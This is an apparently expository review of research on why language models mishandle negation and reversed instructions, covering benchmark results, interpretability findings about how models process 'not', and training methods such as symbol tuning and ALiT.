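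Wording mattered less when any length from 8 to 12 words was acceptable. Compliance was 89.4% with the positive wording, 85.8% with direct negation and 80.6% with avoidance. The order reversed when the task was to output only JSON, with compliance at 13.1%, 16.1% and 20.6% respectively. Nearly all the JSON failures were outputs that the checker couldn't parse, so this test may reflect formatting habits more than the effect of negation. Still, it contradicts the claim that negative wording always lowers compliance.

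### Unwilling or unable?

*Inverse IFEval* sorts its unconventional requests into eight types and tests 22 models from 2025 on them. The table gives the English scores, in percent, of four of the models. All but the last reasoned before answering.

| Type of instruction | o3-high | Claude 4 Opus | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-235B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | 56.7 | 29.6 | 65.9 | 34.8 |
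| Intentional textual flaws | 88.4 | 83.7 | 68.2 | 35.7 |
| Code without comments | 82.9 | 80.1 | 85.0 | 85.4 |
| Counter-conventional formatting | 68.4 | 47.5 | 71.7 | 21.7 |
| Deliberately incorrect answers | 78.9 | 90.3 | 32.6 | 21.9 |
| Instructional induction | 70.6 | 61.9 | 63.2 | 46.8 |
| Mid-turn instruction modification | 84.6 | 61.1 | 77.8 | 59.3 |
| Counterfactual answering | 82.1 | 85.2 | 75.9 | 51.9 |
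| Overall | 75.7 | 67.2 | 64.6 | 40.3 |

OpenAI's o3-high had the best overall score. Some models that do well on ordinary instructions did badly on this test. For example, Qwen3-235B Instruct ranked 5th on IFEval, a standard test of instruction-following, but 15th on this one.

Two of the types are plain prohibitions, and their results differ too much for either one to represent prohibitions in general. Qwen3-235B Instruct followed the instruction to leave comments out of its code 85.4% of the time, but followed the instruction to give advice without lists or separate paragraphs only 21.7% of the time.

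The requests for deliberately incorrect answers are harder to follow than they sound. In one example, the model has to answer ten easy questions and get exactly five right. It might fail because it can't keep count, or because its training strongly favors right answers.

Some of the results suggest preference rather than inability. GPT-OSS-120B reasons before answering and scored at least 63% on every other type, but only 32.6% on this one and 13.6% on its Chinese version. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 58.4% in English and 94.6% in Chinese, on translations of the same questions. It evidently had the ability, so something else must explain most of its English failures. Inability probably plays a larger part in models that don't reason. Qwen3-30B scored 14.3% in its ordinary version and 57.4% in its reasoning version, as one would expect if the task takes planning.

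A model that refuses to give a wrong answer has failed to follow the instruction, and the score should count this as a failure. But that model has at least understood the request, whereas one that gives ten right answers without comment may have missed it. The benchmark reports a single score for each type, which doesn't separate these two kinds of failure.

Honesty is a weak reason to refuse a request for a wrong answer, because the answer doesn't deceive the person who asked for it. It's a much better reason to object in the question-correction tests. In one of these, two workshops make 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the model has to choose how many they make in 20 days. The answer is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519. A model earns credit for pointing out the error instead of picking an option.

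Comparing the two types shows what a model tends to favour. GPT-OSS-120B scored 65.9% on question correction and 32.6% on incorrect answers, which looks like a preference for accuracy in both. Claude 4 Opus showed the opposite pattern, with 29.6% and 90.3%, which looks more like taking requests literally. But a model can do well on both types, as o3-mini did with 62.6% and 93.9%.

A tester could separate unwillingness from inability more directly by asking for all ten answers to be wrong, so that the model doesn't have to count. If the model still failed, but complied when the request had a purpose such as writing a quiz, it was probably able to give wrong answers all along.

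### Agreeing or disagreeing with a prohibition

A model may also have to judge a prohibition instead of obeying one. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas, such as whether a poor man should rob a store to pay for his daughter's surgery. The models had to agree or disagree with either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store". Elkins and Chun stress that this measures how stable a model's opinion is, not whether it follows instructions. A model with unstable opinions could still obey a clear ban.

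Let *p*₀ be the share of times that a model agrees with "should" and *p*₁ the share of times that it agrees with "should not". A model that takes a consistent side agrees with exactly one of the two, so *p*₀ + *p*₁ = 1. The deviation is

*D* = *p*₀ + *p*₁ − 1.

The value is negative if the model tends to reject both statements and positive if it tends to accept both. Elkins and Chun interpret a negative value as a sign that the model ignores the "not" and a positive one as a sign that it agrees too readily. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), they ran a larger audit of 23 models on the same kinds of dilemma. The last column of the table shows the formula applied to that audit's published rates.

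| Models | Agreed with "should" | Agreed with "should not" | *D* | *D* in the larger audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 24% | 23% | −0.54 | −0.51 |
| US commercial | 25% | 66% | −0.08 | −0.15 |
| Chinese commercial | 37% | 79% | +0.16 | +0.04 |

The small open models rejected about three quarters of the statements, with or without "not", and behaved similarly in both audits. The Chinese models' over-agreement almost disappeared in the larger audit. Many of the models were in both audits, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

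The sign of *D* doesn't fully separate the two failures. A model that ignores "not" has *p*₀ = *p*₁, so *D* equals 2*p*₀ − 1, which is negative for actions the model usually rejects and positive for those it usually accepts. A model that answers "disagree" to everything also gets a negative value. Adding an action that nearly everyone approves of, such as paying for the goods, would help distinguish the two, because a model that ignores "not" would accept both statements about it, while one that always disagrees would reject both.

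Averages can also hide large deviations in opposite directions. The US models had an average *D* of −0.08, which is close to consistent, but on the robbery they agreed with "should" 40% of the time and with "should not" 2% of the time, giving a *D* of −0.58. On the medical dilemmas, commercial models overall agreed with "should" 41% of the time and with "should not" 93% of the time, giving a *D* of +0.34.

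Elkins and Chun seem to misread one of their examples. The small open models always agreed that a soldier should fire on a building and always disagreed that he should not. Elkins and Chun say these models ignored the negation, but by their own scoring the answers are perfectly consistent.

The headline numbers also need careful interpretation. The larger audit reports that small open models endorsed the action 80% of the time when told that the person should not do it. This figure counts every "disagree" with "He should not rob the store" as an endorsement of robbery. But a model might answer "disagree" to oppose the robbery, not the statement.

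This happened often in the smaller audit, in which two people read and coded 198 responses, including the models' reasons. Of 102 responses that the automatic score had counted as endorsing the action, 39 did not endorse it, including 25 that opposed it. About a third of the small open models' responses gave reasons that contradicted the decision. Average endorsement across the 16 models rose from about 28% under "should" to 42% under "should not" by the automatic score, but fell from 34% to 26% by the human coding. The sample is small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the apparent rise may come mostly from the automatic scoring.

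A further complication is that someone can disagree with both statements if they think an action is allowed but not required. The coders found that view in only one response, but they found 23 responses that were undecided or refused to take a side. When Elkins and Chun had GPT-4o mini code the responses instead, it never used either of those categories, so an automatic judge would have hidden the refusals as well.

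## Finding why a model reverts, and training against it

When a model answers "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain, we can't tell from the answer alone what went wrong. The model may have missed the reversal entirely, or it may have detected "not" but given it too little weight to override its prior. Either failure could come from training on too few negative instructions.

| Explanation | Probabilities of the answers | Inside the model | Training |
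|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal not registered | The same with and without "not" | No trace of "not" where the answer forms | The model has to learn what "not" does |
| Registered but outweighed | They move the right way, but often not far enough | Some parts favour the right answer and others the usual one | Strengthening an existing effect should be enough |
| Too few negative instructions | No specific prediction | No specific prediction | More negative instructions should help, even in new wordings |

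### Too few negative instructions?

Suzuki and colleagues point out that earlier tests, which replaced "correct" with "incorrect" in a template, cannot show whether models have trouble with negation itself or are just used to positive instructions. Their own experiment with harmless added phrases gives only indirect evidence on this question. When they added "without generating unrelated text", or the same phrase with a synonym for "unrelated", the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 33.7% to 30.3% for a model with 3 billion parameters and from 34.5% to 20.9% for one with 20 billion.

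The model seems to have reacted to nouns that are typical of certain tasks in its training templates, so the negative word "without" was probably not the main cause. The larger model scored slightly higher than with no added phrase when the phrase ended in "answers" instead of "text", but its score fell by 26.6 points when the phrase ended in "questions". This shows that instruction tuning can attach habits to single words, but it is weak evidence about how models handle "not".

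A shortage of negative instructions in tuning can't be the whole explanation either, because base models, which have had no instruction tuning, also fail.

### Evidence that models register "not"

The best evidence on base models comes from Zhou and colleagues, who tested six models with about 7 billion parameters each. They wrote 81 questions by hand, expanded the set to 162 with GPT-4's help, and put each question into four templates. This gave 648 pairs of prompts like the earlier pair about an animal that is "indeed" or "not" an amphibian.

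All figures in the table are percentages, except for the layers in the last column.

| Model | Standard accuracy | Negated accuracy | Sensitivity | Negated accuracy, late attention off | Layers switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 | 17–32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 | 23–28 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 | 28–36 |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 | 27–42 |
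| Mistral 7B | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 | 18–32 |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 | 21–32 |

The Llama model's negated accuracy of 50.5% shows that it responded to "not", although a score near 50% can look like guessing or a failure to notice the negation. By the mirror identity, the model would have scored only 4.8% if it had ignored "not". The word therefore changed its preferred answer on at least 46 of every hundred prompts. Dropping "indeed" could hardly have caused that many changes by itself, since "frog" is the obvious ending with or without it.

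The sensitivity scores show that the negation shifted the balance between the two answers in the right direction on nearly all the prompts, including most of those the model got wrong. The first explanation is therefore wrong for these models and prompts. The models register the negation, but on about half the prompts its effect is too small to produce the right answer.

### Switching off late attention

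These models process text through a stack of 28 to 42 layers. Each position in the text has a list of numbers that every layer updates by adding its output, and the final list at the last position determines the next word. Besides its attention heads, each layer has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position using only the information already there.

Zhou and colleagues suspected that attention in the later layers takes a shortcut, carrying over what usually goes with "amphibian", such as "frog", whether or not the prompt contains "not". To test this, they restricted the attention heads in a chosen layer and all later ones, so that each position could draw only on itself and on the meaningless marker that opens the text. A restricted head therefore can't bring in anything useful. This is a smaller change than it sounds, because at the last position the models already gave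 64–80% of their attention to these two places.

Restricting attention in the later layers raised accuracy on negated prompts in all six models, including from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama 3.1. Accuracy on ordinary prompts had almost reached its normal level by the layer where the restriction began, so the later attention was adding little on those prompts.

The gains are probably a little too high, because the researchers tried every starting layer and reported the best one on the same prompts. This selection might account for a few points, but hardly for 17. The more important limit is that switching off late attention closed only about a third of the gap between negated and standard accuracy, leaving the rest unexplained. Across the six models, average negated accuracy rose from 52% to 66%, compared with a standard accuracy of 95%.

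A narrower test on Llama 3.1 switched off attention in only a few neighbouring layers at a time. Accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply when attention was switched off around layer 14 and rose when it was switched off around layer 17. Switching it off in much later layers made little difference. So attention that helps with negation and attention that hinders it are only a few layers apart.

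The shortcut seems to develop early in training. Zhou and colleagues also tested copies of OLMo 2 saved at different stages of training. Negated accuracy fell sharply, then partly recovered and levelled off, although the model was sensitive to negation from an early stage. Other researchers found the same U shape across model sizes. The model probably learns that frogs go with amphibians before it learns to give "not" enough weight.

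This also narrows the third explanation. OLMo 2 was still learning to predict ordinary text, so a lack of negative instructions during tuning cannot have caused the drop, though a lack of negation in the text itself might have. Zhang and colleagues found that raising the share of verdicts with "not" was enough to turn GPT-2's falling scores into rising ones.

### Building "not Y" or suppressing Y

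A model could find an operating system that is not open source in two ways. It could favour all operating systems and then suppress the open-source ones, or it could build a representation of "not open source" that leads directly to "Windows". Zhou and colleagues call these suppression and construction, and conclude that models do both but rely more on construction.

The researchers traced how Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B process negation. Attention in the early layers first copies information about "not" to the position of the negated phrase. By layer 4, a simple classifier could detect almost perfectly from the numbers at that position whether the phrase was negated. This shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. Attention in the middle layers then carries the result to the last position. To test whether this step matters, the researchers replaced the output of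 middle-layer attention with its output from the standard prompt, and correct answers often became wrong.

To see what the middle layers contribute, the researchers used the logit lens, a method that translates a layer's output into the words it makes more or less likely. When the prompt said "not gases", the output made "solid" more likely, and for "not located near the ocean" it made "inland" more likely. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, searched the ten words that each of nine layers made most likely for any related to the negated phrase as a whole, and found one in more than 80% of examples. Among the words that the layers made least likely, it found one related to the phrase without "not", such as "Europeans" for "Europe", in just over 30% of examples.

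These percentages are a weak measure of which process matters more. With ninety words to choose from, the judging model can often find one that fits, and far more words fit "not in Asia" than "in Asia". Its instructions even listed "Remaining" as evidence for "not biodegradable", a loose match. A simple control would compare each list with a negated phrase from a different prompt. If the judging model still found a match half the time, the 80% would mean much less.

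The researchers also looked for individual features, which are recurring patterns that a separate program extracts from the MLP outputs. They checked about 20 examples and found 13 interpretable features, spread over eight of the examples, that made the right kind of answer more likely. One made "Windows" and ".exe" more likely after a request for operating systems that are not open source. The words that these features made less likely were mostly meaningless, which fits construction better than suppression. In the other 12 or so examples, the researchers found no interpretable features.

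### A signal that means "not"

Yoon and colleagues looked inside four instruction-tuned models, mainly Google's Gemma 3 12B, as the models answered the negated questions from the team's benchmark. For most of this work, the team used only questions on which the model had switched to a suitable answer.

They first traced the effect of "not" through the model by swapping parts of the attention output between the plain and the negated question. In Gemma 3 12B, the effect moves first, mostly in layers 8 to 11, to the words that state what kind of answer is needed, such as "the capital of". In layers 22 to 25, it moves from these and other words to the last position. The direct route from "not" to the last position has almost no effect.

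At the last position, "not" changes the running list of numbers in much the same way whatever the question is about. Individual changes had an average similarity of 0.85 to the mean change, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The researchers call this shared change the negation signal. Subtracting it from the numbers for a negated question brought back the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases, so the signal is part of what makes the model change its answer.

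The signal was much less important in some of the other models. In the main comparison, removing it raised the share of original answers from 13.8% to 40.1% in Gemma 3 4B, but only from 1.1% to 11.6% in Qwen3.5 9B. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing it had no effect at the layer used for that comparison, but had more effect at an earlier layer. A single clear signal may therefore be more typical of Gemma than of language models in general.

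After the signal arrives, three things change:

- Some attention heads take less information from words like "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid".
- Other heads take more from "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city.
- Certain MLP neurons favour a particular alternative, such as "Paris".

To test whether these parts matter, the researchers reset five heads and 256 neurons in Gemma 3 12B to the values they had for the plain question. The model then returned to its original answer on 56.3% of the questions. Resetting randomly chosen parts had very little effect on its preference between the two answers.

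The neurons do more to suppress the original answer than to promote a new one. When the researchers doubled the change that negation causes in these neurons, the original answer, "Madrid", became almost 4,000 times less likely. The alternative also became about three times less likely, so it rose relative to "Madrid" only because the probability of "Madrid" fell much more.

The alternative a model favours also depends mostly on the category and much less on which answer the question rules out. The same neurons push towards similar cities whether the question is about Spain or France. This explains why models so often repeat the ruled-out answer when it is also their usual answer to negated questions.

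### Does confidence cause repetition?

When a model fails, the same changes occur but are smaller. One attention head in Gemma 3 12B normally gives 36–38% of its attention to the words that identify the answer. Under negation, this share fell to 8.6% when the model changed its answer, but only to 17.2% when the model repeated its answer.

If the changes are too weak, strengthening them should correct the answers. Yoon and colleagues tried this on 606 repeated answers. Cutting off what five retrieval heads took from the answer-related words changed only 5% of the answers. Doubling the effect of negation on the 256 neurons changed 41%, and doing both changed 42%. These figures count any new answer, suitable or not. Weakness in the identified parts therefore explains a good share of the failures, but more than half of the answers stayed the same. In the other three models, 54–67% stayed the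 same.

A fixed-size correction would explain why models repeat confident answers more often. Suppose "not" always shifts the balance by 4 nats from "Madrid" toward "Paris". If "Madrid" was ahead by 3 nats, it falls behind by 1 and the model changes its answer. If it was ahead by 6, it stays ahead by 2 and the model repeats it. Rana's experiment with forbidden words is consistent with this, because the model broke the ban far more often when the word had been likely to begin with.

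However, the researchers could not show that confidence causes the repetition. They expected the retrieval heads to support the original answer more strongly in the cases that later failed. In Gemma 3 12B, the support was 0.084 nats in successes and 0.047 in failures, a difference that could be due to chance. Two other models gave similar results, and in Gemma 3 4B the support was clearly weaker in failures. Confidence might come from another part of the model, or the questions a model answers confidently might differ in some other way, such as being about more famous places.

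A more direct test would raise the model's confidence without changing anything else. The tester could train a copy of the model on half of the facts until it was more confident in them, then check whether it repeated those answers more often than the answers for the other half.

### Where the two accounts differ

The studies agree that models register "not" and that its effect is often too weak, but they disagree about what the model does with it. Zhou and colleagues argue that the model works out what "not an amphibian" means, but a separate shortcut then overrides the result. Yoon and colleagues argue that the model weakens the old answer and turns to another answer of the right kind that it favours, without working out what the question excludes. In their account, the fault is in the correction itself, which can be too small or point to the very answer it should avoid.

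Much of this disagreement may come from the prompts. "An animal that is not an amphibian" describes a group with members that a model can represent, such as mammals, while "not the capital of Spain" is so broad that almost every city qualifies. A model could well construct a meaning for the first phrase but fall back on a city it often names for the second.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Yoon and colleagues |
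|---|---|---|
| Models examined in most detail | Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
| Instruction tuning | No | Yes |
| What "not" applies to | A property, such as being an amphibian | A relation, such as being the capital of Spain |
| How the model answers | A comparison of two given words | Free text |
| Main process | Building "not Y" | Weakening the old answer and favouring a substitute |
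| Reason for failure | A competing shortcut in later layers | A correction that is too weak or biased |

The shortcut heads and the retrieval heads might be the same heads, since both carry the usual answer to the last position. But switching them off gave different results. Switching off late attention raised negated accuracy by 17 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, while cutting off five retrieval heads in the instruction-tuned version changed under 3% of its repeated answers. One possible reason is that five heads are a small part of the attention in half a model. Instruction tuning may also have moved the problem elsewhere. Running both interventions on both sets of prompts, in both versions of the model, would settle much of this.

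Yoon and colleagues also contrast their models with people. According to older psychological accounts, people first picture the original statement and then reject it. The contrast is a hypothesis, because Yoon and colleagues tested no people and cite later research suggesting that these steps can overlap.

Neither study covers explicit instructions to give a wrong answer or swap two labels. GPT-4's near-total failure on swapped "entailment" labels might have the same cause, but nobody outside OpenAI can check, because the studies' methods require access to the model's internals.

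### Training on arbitrary labels

If the prior outweighs the reversal, one remedy is to train the model to rely less on the usual meaning of labels. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* tried this in 2023 on Flan-PaLM. The researchers took 22 datasets, removed the instructions, and replaced the labels in each prompt with symbols from a set of about 30,000 numbers, letter combinations and words. A review might have the label "foo" in one prompt and a number in another, so the model could infer the right label only from the examples.

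The training contained no flipped labels. The table shows how it affected reversed accuracy on six datasets with flipped examples, where chance is 50%.

| Flan-PaLM model | Before | More instruction tuning | Symbol tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 26.5% | 26.3% | 53.0% |
| 62 billion | 23.8% | 24.2% | 57.5% |
| 62 billion, longer pretraining | 27.3% | 26.5% | 62.3% |
| 540 billion | 20.7% | 19.2% | 54.7% |

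The same amount of further instruction tuning changed almost nothing, so the gain came from the arbitrary labels, not from extra training. But three of the four averages are close to chance. On some datasets the models followed the flipped labels, with accuracy well above 50%. On the others, symbol tuning seems to have weakened the prior without teaching the models to overcome it.

Words worked better as symbols than numbers or letter combinations at every model size where the researchers compared the three. Training the smallest model only on numbers raised its score to just 33.3%, and training it on letter combinations raised it to 34.3%. Words may work best because the model has to practise ignoring meanings, and a random number has little meaning to ignore.

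The training lowered the smallest model's scores by 6 to 7 points on prompts with ordinary labels. The model may have learned to treat every label as arbitrary, even when the label's meaning would have helped. The larger models improved slightly on these prompts, and their scores on two broad tests, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, changed by no more than about a point.

Symbol tuning teaches models to learn from examples. This skill is more general than the flipped-label test, since the models never saw that test in training. The training prompts contained no instructions, so the models had no practice in following them, and the researchers did not test whether the models would follow an instruction to swap labels. Symbol tuning might not help a user who gives an instruction without examples.

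### Demanding a larger correction

Yoon and colleagues based their training method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT), on their diagnosis. ALiT enlarges the change that "not" already makes, and does so more when the model was more confident in its original answer.

Before a model calculates probabilities, it gives every possible next word a score, called a logit. If a word scores *s* after the plain question and *s*′ after the negated one, its target score is

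target = *s* + *β*(*s*′ − *s*).

With *β* = 1, the target is the model's current score for the negated question. A larger *β* extends the change in the same direction. The method uses the smallest *β* at which some other word outscores the original answer by as much as the original answer outscored the next-best word on the plain question.

Suppose "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" scores 6 on the plain question, a lead of 4. Adding "not" changes the scores to 8 and 7, so the model still answers "Madrid". To reverse the original lead and put "Paris" ahead by 4, *β* has to be about 2.67, which gives target scores of 4.67 for "Madrid" and 8.67 for "Paris". If "Madrid" had started at 12 and dropped by the same 2 points, its original lead would have been 6, and *β* would have to be 4 to reverse it.

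The training then minimises a loss with two parts:

loss = *D*(new model on the negated question ‖ target) + 4 × *D*(old model on the plain question ‖ new model on the plain question).

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero when they are identical. The first part pulls the model towards the target. The second penalises any change in how the model answers the plain question, to guard against the trade-off that Jang and colleagues found when they trained models on negated prompts alone.

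The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on 14,951 pairs of questions from the PopQA part of their benchmark and compared ALiT with three standard methods. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to give an answer borrowed from another question of the same sort, such as "Rome" for the question about Spain. Unlikelihood training only made the original answer less likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trained the model to prefer the borrowed answer to the original. All three also included the penalty for changing answers to plain questions.

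The table shows results on the benchmark's other five sources, which the training did not use. Diversity is 100% minus the share of the most common answer, averaged over groups of similar questions. The last column is the average score on four tests of general ability.

| Method | Answer change rate | Changed answers of the right kind | Diversity | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% | 78.0% |
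| ALiT | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% | 77.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% | 77.0% |
| Unlikelihood training | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% | 78.0% |
| DPO | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% | 77.4% |

DPO has the highest answer change rate, but almost half of its new answers were the wrong kind of answer. Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of originally correct answers that changed to something suitable, which is about 83% for ALiT, 86% for supervised fine-tuning, and 52% for each of the other two. Supervised fine-tuning does slightly better than ALiT unless diversity is also counted.

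On the PopQA questions, supervised fine-tuning reduced diversity to 8.0%, while ALiT kept it at 86.5%. At 8.0%, a single answer made up about 92% of the responses in a typical group. The fine-tuned model had learned to give the same answer whenever a question of that sort contained "not". This new habit happens to pass the test, but it fails whenever the stock answer is the one to avoid.

A further breakdown separates questions by whether the original answer is also the model's most common answer to negated questions. Yoon and colleagues report that when it is, supervised fine-tuning lowered the answer change rate from 34.2% to 18.8%, while ALiT raised it to 40.2%. They report a rate of 67.1% for ALiT on the remaining questions. Both ALiT figures are below its overall rates of 85.0% and 96.6%, so the breakdown must come from a different set of questions or contain an error. It is therefore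 weak evidence that ALiT avoids the bias.

The gain from ALiT carried over to logic puzzles and questions about images, so the model learned more than the training questions. But all six sources use the same four negative expressions in the same sort of question, and the researchers did not test "incorrect", prohibitions or orders to give a wrong answer. On IFEval, which tests ordinary instruction-following, the score rose only from 80.2% to 80.4%. The evidence so far suggests that ALiT makes the model respond more strongly to "not" in a question, which is useful but narrower than following instructions in general.

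The model might even change answers that should stay the same. The penalty discourages this on plain questions, but the training includes no questions with an unusual word that shouldn't affect the answer. The earlier control question, "What is officially the capital of Spain?", would test whether the model had learned to react to unusual wording. Questions where "not" doesn't reverse anything, such as "Which city, if I'm not mistaken, is the capital of Spain?", would be a harder test.

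### Fine-tuning on flipped answers

The most direct remedy is to train on the reversed task. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* did this with Navigate, the puzzle about whether a series of steps leads back to the start. The researchers swapped "Yes" and "No" in every answer, gave the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 up to 150 solved puzzles, and kept another 100 for testing.

Fine-tuning worked much better than just putting the solved puzzles in the prompt, and it worked best when each training prompt contained several solved puzzles instead of one. With only a few puzzles, every method did worse than chance because the model still gave the usual answers.

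In another version, the researchers began every prompt with a warning that all answers were flipped and told the model to "Always reply with the opposite of what you consider the right answer!" Both kinds of fine-tuning then worked considerably better.

The improvement shows that a clear instruction and training can work together, but not that the trained model obeys the instruction. The warning was the same in every training and test prompt, so the model never had to check whether it was there. It could have learned to give the opposite answer to any Navigate puzzle, with the warning only helping it learn this faster. The study aimed to adapt models to a given task with little data, and a habit of reversing answers is enough for that.

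Removing the warning from the trained model's prompt and asking for ordinary answers would show whether it had learned to follow instructions or had learned a new habit. If it follows instructions, it should go back to answering "Yes" for a route that returns to the start, instead of still saying "No".

As with negated prompts, a better training set would contain both versions of every puzzle. The tester could then try the model on reversals it wasn't trained on, such as swapped labels for film reviews or a request for an incorrect option. Success on those would be much stronger evidence that the model follows instructions than any score on Navigate would be.
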